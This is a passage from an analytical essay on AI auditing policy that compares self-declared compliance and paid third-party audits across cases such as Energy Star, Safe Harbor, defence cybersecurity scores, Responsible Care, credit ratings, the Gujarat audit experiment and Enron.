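The objection that certificates go out of date is the easiest to answer. A certificate can name the model version, tools and settings it covers and expire when any of them changes, much as Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier audits. Gerchick and colleagues want every hiring audit to state the tool's version number, the date it was first used and the period its data covers. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits. Some of the 2024 reports also appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's. Stating these details lets a buyer spot an outdated certificate, but a developer that changes its system every week would spend most of the year without a valid one.

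Retesting when a system changes would fill that gap better than AIUC-1's quarterly retests. In the earlier example of weekly changes, suppose that an automated test after each change caught 80% of the failures and the developer fixed them. The chance that the audit's conclusion still held after a year would rise from 35% to 81%. But someone has to decide which changes count, and a developer free to call its own changes minor would have the same kind of discretion that New York's employers had. It would be safer to run the automated tests after every change and call in the auditor for those that add abilities or tools. Developers that rent a model would also need their supplier to tell them when it changes, which they can't take for granted. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning.

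Neither remedy helps if auditors don't know how to measure safety. The best response to that problem is to certify companies' practices before the behaviour of their AI systems. Auditors already have standards for practices, and BSA itself supports laws requiring companies to run risk management programmes, which an outsider could check. Certifying practices first answers much of the industry's case against auditing now, but it makes audit-washing easier. Google's privacy assessment reviewed its practices and didn't reveal that the company was losing in court.

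None of these replies addresses fragmentation, which depends on whether states accept the same standards. The working groups that California will convene under SB 813 could reduce it by adopting international standards where they exist, so that developers could reuse an audit elsewhere.

Audit-washing is the hardest objection to meet. Preventing it would require a scope that the audited firm cannot choose, a pass mark, and publication of failures as well as passes. Local Law 144 required publication, but employers with bad results had good reason to risk the fine for not publishing, because the audit could become evidence against them in a discrimination case. Lawmakers could probably get more firms to publish by protecting them from lawsuits over the published results, but people rejected by a biased tool would then lose some of their best evidence.

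## Do firms declare honestly when nobody checks?

Manufacturers seem to have been mostly honest in the early years of the Energy Star label, even though they were unlikely to be caught lying. They certified their own products, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which created the label in 1992, tested none of them for the first ten years. By the end of 2006, when about 44,000 models qualified, it had tested only 160. When the agency's inspector general bought a batch of labelled products and sent them to a laboratory, almost all passed.

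### Energy Star

For the EPA Office of Inspector General's *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009), investigators bought two units each of 60 labelled models of DVD and audio equipment, computer monitors and printers. NIST tested all 120 units, and 118 met the specification. The two that failed were the same model of printer, which took too long to enter sleep mode.

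This is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, because a manufacturer has no reason to lie about a test that its product passes. The investigators also tested 30 units without the label, and 18 of them met the specification. EPA typically aimed to set its specifications so that only the most efficient quarter of products would qualify, but the one for DVD equipment dated from 2003, and most products could meet it by the time of the tests.

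Household appliances did worse in pilot tests that the Department of Energy (DOE), which helped run Energy Star, began in 2010. With over 40% of the tests complete, 16% of refrigerators, 18% of clothes washers and 29% of room air conditioners had failed, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *Energy Star failings*. These were first-round results, and DOE planned to retest the failed models. Some failures may also have been honest mistakes. The manufacturer Haier, for example, concluded that a defective part might have made four of its freezers use more energy than it had reported.

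Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), tested Energy Star by submitting false declarations itself. Its investigators invented four manufacturers, each with a website and a rented mailbox, and all four became Energy Star partners within two weeks (*Energy Star Program*, 2010). The investigators then submitted 20 invented products. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, and an air cleaner whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached.

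Four of the 20 products needed outside verification. Energy Star rejected two of these, a fan and a light bulb, after following up on the verification. It approved the third, an air cleaner, because officials accepted an email saying the product met the safety standard, and it never responded about the fourth. Of the 16 products that needed no outside verification, it approved 14 and rejected none. Officials told GAO that the threat of prosecution deterred false claims, but the warning about prosecution appeared on only some of the forms and cited the wrong part of the US Code.

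GAO showed that a dishonest firm could easily get the label, while the inspector general's test suggested that few electronics firms had needed to cheat. Real manufacturers also had more to lose than GAO's invented ones, because they had brands to protect and competitors sometimes tested their products. Complaints from competitors led to a 2008 agreement between DOE and LG over how to test certain refrigerators, and DOE later ordered LG to remove the label from some of them.

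Since 1 January 2011, manufacturers have needed an outside body to certify their products before they can use the Energy Star label. DOE (2013) explains that EPA must recognise both this body and the laboratory that supplies the test data. The certification bodies then test at least 10% of certified basic models, according to *ENERGY STAR Testing and Verification*. If they test 10% a year and choose at random, a model on sale for three years has a 27% chance of being tested at least once. Manufacturers can dispute a failure, but Energy Star's *Verification testing* says that the programme publishes a list of the products it disqualifies.

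EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports that the certification bodies tested 1,218 models in 2023 and 94% complied. That is lower than the 98% in the inspector general's test, but the 2023 figure covers products ranging from boilers to vending machines. The appliances that did badly in 2010 make a better comparison. In 2023, after tests of 19 clothes washer models and 20 room air conditioner models, EPA disqualified one washer and no air conditioners. The samples are small, and a model can fail a first test without being disqualified, so these figures only suggest that outside certification helped.

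Energy Star's main problem since then has been political. EPA planned to end it in 2025. In September 2026, EPA and DOE finalised a transition plan (Freedman 2026, *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*). One energy-efficiency supporter was encouraged by DOE's success with a similar partnership, the Better Buildings Initiative.

### Safe Harbor and its successors

From 2000, Safe Harbor let American companies receive personal data from the European Union. Each year, a company certified to the US Department of Commerce that it followed seven privacy principles, and the department put the company on a public list. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could prosecute false claims as deceptive business practices.

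*The US Safe Harbor* (2008), by the Australian consultancy Galexia, compared the official list of members with what companies said on their websites. It identified 206 organisations that claimed to be members but were not, some of them for several years. Private trustmark schemes, the kind of business that TRUSTe ran, had accredited 36 of the 206 as current members. Galexia also found that 478 of the list's 1,597 entries were for organisations that had left, ceased to exist or failed to renew.

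Many genuine members did not follow the principles either. Only 348 passed Galexia's check on the principle requiring a way to resolve complaints, and Galexia doubted that many of those would meet the other six. Some members' privacy policies were two sentences long. Others sent complaints to an arbitration service that charged $350 to $800 an hour, and they either did not mention the cost or expected the consumer to share it.

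Anyone with a web browser could have found the 206 false claims, but the US Department of Commerce had apparently not looked for them. World Privacy Forum's *The US Department of Commerce and International Privacy Activities* found no evidence that the department had ever audited the scheme. According to the same report, the department had been warned by a 2004 study of 401 participants, which found "numerous" deficiencies.

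The FTC began to act in 2009. Hunton Privacy Blog's *FTC Takes Additional Safe Harbor Related Enforcement Actions* (2009) reported settlements with six companies over false claims of membership. All six had been members but had let their certification lapse, according to Foley & Lardner's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified*. The settlements barred the companies from misrepresenting their membership again. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for breaking a later order, so a company that made a false claim risked little more than bad publicity and legal fees. The six cases were also few compared with the 206 false claims. The FTC later brought cases against Google, Facebook and MySpace, but in 2013 Galexia told the European Parliament that the level of false claims was still high.

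The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015, mainly because of American surveillance. Its replacement, Privacy Shield, kept self-certification but required the Commerce Department to review applications before listing a company and to search for false claims. From 2019 the department also spot-checked 30 companies a month. The European Commission complained that these checks dealt mostly with formalities, such as whether a privacy policy was online.

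The same court struck down Privacy Shield in 2020, again over surveillance. Neither ruling addressed whether companies' declarations were true. The current Data Privacy Framework dates from July 2023 and also relies on annual self-certification, enforced mainly by the FTC. A lower EU court upheld it in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed. American companies could still certify themselves under it at the start of 2026.

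### Defence contractors' security scores

American defence contractors had much more reason than Safe Harbor members to exaggerate their compliance, because complying was expensive and contracts depended on it. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information have had to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST. At first, a contractor declared compliance simply by accepting the contract.

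In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that a group of contractors it had visited had not consistently put the required controls in place. The faults included weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and unfixed known vulnerabilities. The contractors had agreed to take these basic measures. The inspector general did not choose the contractors at random, so the findings do not give a failure rate for the whole industry.

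From November 2020, the US Department of Defense required contractors to have a score for how well they met cybersecurity requirements. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance. The lowest possible score is −203. Most contractors calculated their own scores and entered them in a government database.

MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired calculated a score of −142 and told the company that it had implemented only 22% of the controls. MORSECORP did not correct its score in the database until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case. This single case does not show how common false scores are.

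A whistleblower brought the MORSECORP case under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. This makes false declarations more likely to be discovered when an enforcer cannot inspect a company's internal operations. California's SB 53 protects AI developers' employees who report serious dangers, but it does not pay them for reporting.

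The department decided that it needed outside assessments as well. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification has three levels and is entering contracts in phases:

| Phase | Start date in the rule | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Certification by an outside assessor for many Level 2 contracts |
| 3 | 10 November 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 |
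| 4 | 10 November 2028 | The full requirements in all applicable contracts |

Self-declaration will remain the most common route. The department estimated that 63% of the companies covered would need only a Level 1 self-assessment against 15 basic requirements, while 35% would need an outside assessor for Level 2. At all three levels, a senior official must affirm every year that the company still complies, which gives prosecutors a named person and a dated statement.

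### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry started a code called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required its members to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices but let each company set its own pollution targets. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

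Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members polluted less as a result. In their 2000 paper, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical facilities had reported to EPA between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and type of production:

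relative emissions = actual emissions − (α + β₁s + β₂s²)

Here *s* is the facility's size, measured by number of employees. King and Lenox estimated α, β₁ and β₂ separately for each branch of the industry in each year, and expressed the result on a standard scale. A positive figure means a facility was dirtier than similar ones, and a fall from year to year means it improved relative to them.

Firms were more likely to belong to the programme if they polluted more than others in their branch of the industry, or if their branch was a heavily polluting one. Members then improved no faster than non-members. In King and Lenox's simpler models they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms. That stricter test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The evidence that the programme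 failed to speed up members' improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed their improvement.

King and Lenox thought that membership worked as a "smoke screen" because it made careful and careless companies look alike to outsiders. They also considered other explanations: members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more accurately, and the code covered more than routine pollution. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that membership reduced accidents at chemical plants but increased toxic air pollution.

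The association has since added outside checks. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to a reply to the research, quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The trade journalist Nick Basta later called its compulsory compliance and auditing "remarkable" for a programme that may have begun as a defence against regulation. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise. None of this establishes that members' emissions fell faster after auditing began, which researchers could test only by repeating the comparison with non-members for the later years.

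### Boeing's authorised representatives

Aircraft certification has detailed standards, traceable products and a regulator that can ground a fleet, which is everything that supporters of self-declaration ask for. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. They answer to the FAA for this work, but the manufacturer pays them and decides on their promotions.

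Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House Transportation Committee published the figures in 2020, after the aircraft's two fatal crashes. These answers do not prove that anyone approved a design they should have rejected, but the committee also found that Boeing's representatives had failed to pass on important information. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the new flight control software activated wrongly, a delay the pilot judged would be catastrophic in flight. Some of the representatives knew about this and did not tell the FAA.

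Boeing also admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the same software. The FAA's strong enforcement powers did not help beforehand, because the agency relied on Boeing for the facts that would have led it to use those powers.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves each representative individually, and the law forbids manufacturers to interfere with the representatives' work. When the FAA interviewed 32 of Boeing's representatives in 2021, about a third still reported difficulties in working independently. The FAA also took over the final safety approval of each new 737 MAX in 2019 and did not let Boeing resume any of that work until September 2025.

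### AI companies' voluntary commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024.

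The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Watermarking and similar labels for AI-generated content scored highest, at 92%, partly because half of the companies made no audio or images and so had nothing to label.

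A company with a low score may still have kept its promises, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. The commitments were also vaguely worded, and two researchers who scored every indicator separately disagreed on about a quarter of them. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how much an outsider could confirm, which for many promises was very little.

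In the next round of promises, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish policies on the gravest risks of their models by a set deadline. Most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, missed at least part of the promise, according to a February 2025 press release from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reprinted in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, later graded 12 published frameworks against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. The median score was about 18%, a third of the 54% that a company would score if it copied the best practice of each of its peers.

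Companies can also change what they promised. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and companies score higher on its index for answering its survey, so the grades partly reflect its priorities. The changes to the pledges are easier to confirm because the companies publish their frameworks.

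An AI developer that finds its own safety standard inconvenient can rewrite it and still truthfully declare that it complies. A chemical company could not rewrite the Responsible Care code on its own, so if it ignored the code, it was in breach. SB 53 requires the AI developer to publish the change and the reasons for it, but does not stop it from lowering the standard.

### Where declarations hold up

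The clearest evidence on what keeps declarations honest comes from income tax. Americans declare all their income on the same form, under the same penalties for lying. The Internal Revenue Service estimates that they misreport about 1% of wages, which employers also report to it, and about 55% of income that nobody else reports. Some of the gap exists because employers deduct tax from wages, but an independent record also greatly reduces misreporting.

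American nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends people to assess its members' plants. This scheme worked better than Responsible Care, and King and Lenox cite research that credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. A government regulator backed the institute. Twice the institute passed its assessment to the regulator, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute's success is therefore evidence for inspection backed by the threat of enforcement, and much less for unchecked declarations.

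| Declaration | Independent evidence | Likely cost of a false claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages on a US tax return | Employers' reports, matched routinely | Tax owed, plus penalties | About 1% misreported |
| Energy Star electronics, 2009 | Laboratory tests, rarely done | Loss of the label | 98% of units passed an easy standard |
| Energy Star appliances, 2010 | Laboratory tests, rarely done until that year | Loss of the label | 16% to 29% of models failed a first test |
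| Safe Harbor membership, 2008 | A public list that officials did not compare with websites | An order not to repeat the claim | 206 false claims |
| Defence security scores | Inside the contractor | Millions of dollars, if a whistleblower or assessor finds out | Basic controls missing at contractors that inspectors visited |
| AI companies' White House commitments | Mostly inside the company | Bad publicity | Public evidence for 53% of indicators on average |

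Firms generally declare honestly only when somebody with the power to punish them checks routinely, as tax authorities do and as the regulator that buys and crashes new cars does. Safe Harbor's 206 false claims show that the mere possibility of a check is not enough. Heavy penalties are not enough either, since defence contractors faced them, but the evidence was on their own networks and many could expect that nobody would look. Electronics makers are the exception. Their declarations were accurate with hardly any checks, but they were declaring something already true of most products on the market.

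Outsiders can check some of an AI developer's claims by testing its public chatbot, but they cannot test the work it does internally. Publishing more would help them check some of the claims about internal work, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fully disclosing how a developer protects its model weights could weaken that protection. An outsider would therefore have to inspect it in confidence.

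## Do auditors report honestly when the audited firm pays them?

If an audit is confidential, buyers see only the verdict and have to trust the auditor. How far they should depends partly on what the auditor would gain by lying. Suppose that a client doesn't deserve its certificate. The certifier earns *f* by passing it anyway and loses *L* if somebody finds out, which happens with probability *p*. A certifier that cares only about money passes the client when

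f > p × L

With *f* at $30,000 and *p* at 1%, the break-even loss is $3 million. A certifier that would lose $2 million expects the lie to cost it $20,000 on average, which is less than *f*, so it passes the client. A certifier that would lose $4 million expects a cost of $40,000 and refuses.

The amount *f* can be future income rather than the fee on the invoice. Certifiers of management systems usually charge for an audit whether or not the client passes, but by failing a client they risk losing the later surveillance visits, the recertification audit and any other work the client might have bought.

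### Reputation and shopping around

Auditors often argue that their reputation keeps them honest. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modelled when this is true of credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In their model, the agency receives an imperfect signal about whether an investment is good, then proposes a rating. The issuer (the firm selling the investment) pays only if it decides to publish the rating, so an agency that proposes a bad one earns nothing. Investors can discover a lie only if the investment defaults. The agency therefore inflates the rating when

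fee > e × d × R

Here *e* is the chance that the agency's bad signal is right, *d* is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and *R* is the value of the agency's reputation. This is the earlier condition with the probability of discovery split into *e* and *d*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the signal is right 80% of the time and that 10% of bad investments default. The chance of discovery is 8%, so an agency offered $400,000 stays honest if its reputation is worth more than $5 million. If only 2% of bad investments default, as might happen in a boom, its reputation has to be worth more than $25 million. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more inflated ratings in booms, when more investors also take ratings at face value.

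Even honest rating agencies can mislead investors if issuers choose which ratings to publish. If an honest auditor mistakenly passes 20% of bad clients, a bad client that tries two auditors whose mistakes are independent has a 36% chance of at least one pass. With four, the chance is 59%. Bolton and colleagues found that for a wide range of values in their model, two competing agencies served the market worse than a monopoly, although two ratings could have given investors more information.

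One proposed remedy for biased credit ratings is to make issuers pay before they know the rating and to publish every rating they request. Upfront payment removes the agency's reward for a favourable rating, and publication leaves issuers no reason to shop around for a better one. But an agency that gets paid regardless has less reason to work carefully, so the proposal also includes oversight of its methods.

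Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, asked what a certifier would have to charge to stay honest. His certifier serves one client after another and loses all its business once consumers catch it issuing a false certificate. Product quality runs from 0 to 1, and consumers pay what they think a product is worth. The certifier refuses even the most tempting bribe when

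λ(1 − F) ≤ [δ ÷ (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2F)(F − c)

The left side is the value of the bribe to the certifier. A client that would otherwise go uncertified will pay a bribe of up to 1 − *F* for the top grade, where *F* is the normal fee. The certifier can use only a share λ of the bribe. (A bribe paid as a consulting contract is worth less than cash because the certifier has to do some consulting.) The right side is the future profit from honesty. At fee *F*, a share 1 − 2*F* of clients want certification, and each brings in the fee minus the inspection cost *c*. The fraction with δ adds up this profit over all later clients, where δ is the value today of a dollar earned from the next client.

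A certifier that charges barely more than its costs has little future profit to lose by taking a bribe, so low fees make honest certification harder to sustain. Strausz shows that the fee may even have to exceed what a monopolist would choose, but the benefit of the higher fee can be tiny. With no inspection costs and cash bribes, raising the fee from the monopoly level to the level that best deters bribery lowers the smallest discount factor (δ) that keeps the certifier honest only from 0.857 to 0.854.

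The number of certifiers matters much more. If all the future profits in a market are worth $10 million, a sole certifier would refuse any bribe smaller than that, but each of five equal competitors, with only a fifth of those profits to lose, would accept one of $2 million. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly.

Certifiers can also cheat by skipping the work. Strausz describes a German laboratory that carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease, mainly to save money. In 2002 the government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle.

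### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

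Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, then about $480, for an audit. Measuring everything properly at a textile factory, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for the reform, which ran through 2009 and 2010:

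1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and usually a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when or where they would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

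The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at a sample of these plants, which let Duflo and colleagues compare the auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems:

| | Plant chooses and pays | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
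| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap, which Duflo and colleagues treat as false reports | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checkers' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The readings for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, show how auditors cheated. Under the old system, they reported that 93% of plants met the limit, and most of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of it. A reading slightly below the limit keeps the plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously good. The back-checkers found that 59% of readings were over the limit. The reform reduced this pattern of false reporting but did not eliminate it.

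Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010, audited plants that had hired them and plants assigned to them at the same time. These firms reported more pollution at the assigned plants, so the reform didn't work merely by attracting more honest firms.

Plants also polluted less once their auditors became more honest. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants with reformed audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings are spread.) The size of this reduction is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14.

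The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the pollution cuts, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved harsh penalties for extreme violations, so honest reports gave other plants little to fear. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, compared with over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

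### Which part of the reform worked?

In the Gujarat experiment by Duflo and colleagues, every reformed plant had an auditor who was randomly assigned, paid centrally, paid a higher fee and subject to back-checks. Because these changes came together, the experiment could not separate their effects. It therefore can't establish that audited firms should stop paying their auditors, although people sometimes cite it as evidence for that.

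Bonuses for accurate reporting began a year after the other reforms. The pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants had been falling, but it rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses helped, unless something else changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks helped, since auditors who had recently experienced one reported more accurately at plants that still chose and paid them.

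The higher fee probably did little by itself. It gave auditors about 21,000 rupees more than usual, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 more. So on average, an auditor could have made more by inventing readings for a client than by taking real ones under the reform.

Duflo and colleagues expect each part to depend on the others. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee or return some of it to the client. If firms chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business. The old fee would not have covered the measurements, even with assigned auditors.

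By a tentative estimate, the reform costs $1,300 per plant and yields $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. Gujarat's regulator introduced random assignment of auditors in 2015. A two-year test may still be too short, because back-checkers and auditors could eventually start to collude.

### Bond ratings

In the 1970s, the main American bond rating agencies changed who paid them, without Gujarat's other reforms. Moody's and Standard and Poor's (S&P) had sold their ratings to investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers, and the difference disappeared after S&P switched.

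S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved the issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's ratings with Moody's, so a general improvement in the bond market can't explain the rise.

Higher ratings could still be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same switch and reports that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency access to private information. Both results can be true, since an agency could learn more from a client and also rate it more leniently.

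More recent evidence makes it harder to attribute the leniency to better information. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. Under a $2.25 billion credit facility that Disney arranged in 2005, for example, a downgrade from A+ to A cost nothing, but a further downgrade to A− could have cost up to $225,000 a year. Agencies were 26% less likely to downgrade a borrower in a given quarter when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. If they cared only about credit risk, such thresholds should make no difference to them.

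Herpfer and Maturana found the effect in the same loans over time, so it doesn't simply reflect which firms choose this kind of debt. It also persisted when commodity prices collapsed, a shock that the affected firms could hardly hide from the agencies. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients.

S&P and Moody's paid large settlements to the US government over their inflated ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and promised impartial ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the settlements reduced the favouritism in the loans they studied. A large penalty may do little if the agency doubts its next favour will be noticed, and a downgrade that comes a few months late is easy to defend as a judgement call.

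Letting investors pay doesn't guarantee neutrality either, because an investor who owns a bond would like its rating to stay high. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises preliminary evidence that ratings under this arrangement can favour the client's position, but less so when the rated company has more sophisticated investors. The same could happen with an AI auditor paid by customers who have built their business on the developer's model.

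### Car inspections and factory audits

Competition among auditors should keep fees down, but clients may also look for the most lenient auditor. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied whether competition makes inspectors more lenient, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 American facilities. Drivers want their cars to pass, and can go elsewhere next time if a facility fails their car. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

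Bennett and colleagues think the problem is worse where the law restricts price competition, because a garage that can't offer a lower price can still offer an easier test. They did not assign competitors at random, so places with many garages could differ in other ways. But garages lost future business when they failed cars, which is direct evidence of the incentive to pass them.

Western brands that buy clothes, toys or electronics from overseas suppliers often send auditors to check for problems such as child labour and unsafe buildings. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

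Payment was only one influence on what auditors reported. Short and colleagues also found fewer reported violations when the audit team had visited the supplier before, when its members had less experience or training, and when all of them were men. These findings don't directly measure honesty, because nobody repeated the audits. A supplier that an auditor has visited before may have fixed its problems, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run. The link with training is harder to explain by differences between suppliers, and suggests that auditors miss many violations even when they aren't trying to please the client.

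### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Concern for its reputation should have made Arthur Andersen a strict auditor. Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000, slightly more than half of it for consulting and other services. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion the following year, so Enron supplied well under 1% of it. If exposure would cost Andersen just one year's revenue, protecting Enron for one year's fees made financial sense only if the chance of exposure was below about 0.6%.

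The Andersen partners in Houston who decided what to do about Enron owed much of their standing to this one client, while partners around the world would share the damage from a scandal. They were not weighing the whole firm's interests. In early 2001, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an internal expert who had objected to some of its accounting, Andersen stopped him from advising on the account. Enron went bankrupt that December, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies the following year.

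Earlier penalties had been too small to change these incentives. In June 2001 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Andersen $7 million, less than Enron paid the firm in two months, over its audits of the rubbish collector Waste Management.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, listed companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors hires the auditor instead of the managers whose accounts are being audited. The auditor can't sell the same client most kinds of consulting, and its lead partner must hand over to another partner after five years. Congress did not require companies to change audit firms, although Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of requiring this.

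Strausz thinks the limits on consulting could backfire, because an auditor with less future business has less to lose by cheating. That is true if an auditor that lost its reputation would lose its consulting work too. But Enron could also withdraw its consulting contracts if the auditor displeased it.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose inspectors review a selection of each firm's audits. They found that 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% of those in 2024 lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. At the four largest firms, the 2024 figure was 20%. The inspectors deliberately choose many riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a poorly supported opinion may still be correct. Even so, more than twenty years after Enron, these rates are high for a profession with licences, detailed standards and regular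 inspections.

Auditors have also tried to defeat the inspections. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million, partly because former staff of the oversight board had leaked which audits the inspectors planned to review. KPMG employees then revised the paperwork for some of those audits. The engineering colleges in Gujarat avoided this problem by not announcing their visits.

### PIP breast implants

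Enron's auditor had seen the questionable accounting, but the German certifier TÜV Rheinland missed its client's fraud. It had approved breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). EU law required PIP to have a notified body assess its implants before it could use the CE mark, and PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland to do this.

TÜV Rheinland approved a design that specified a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

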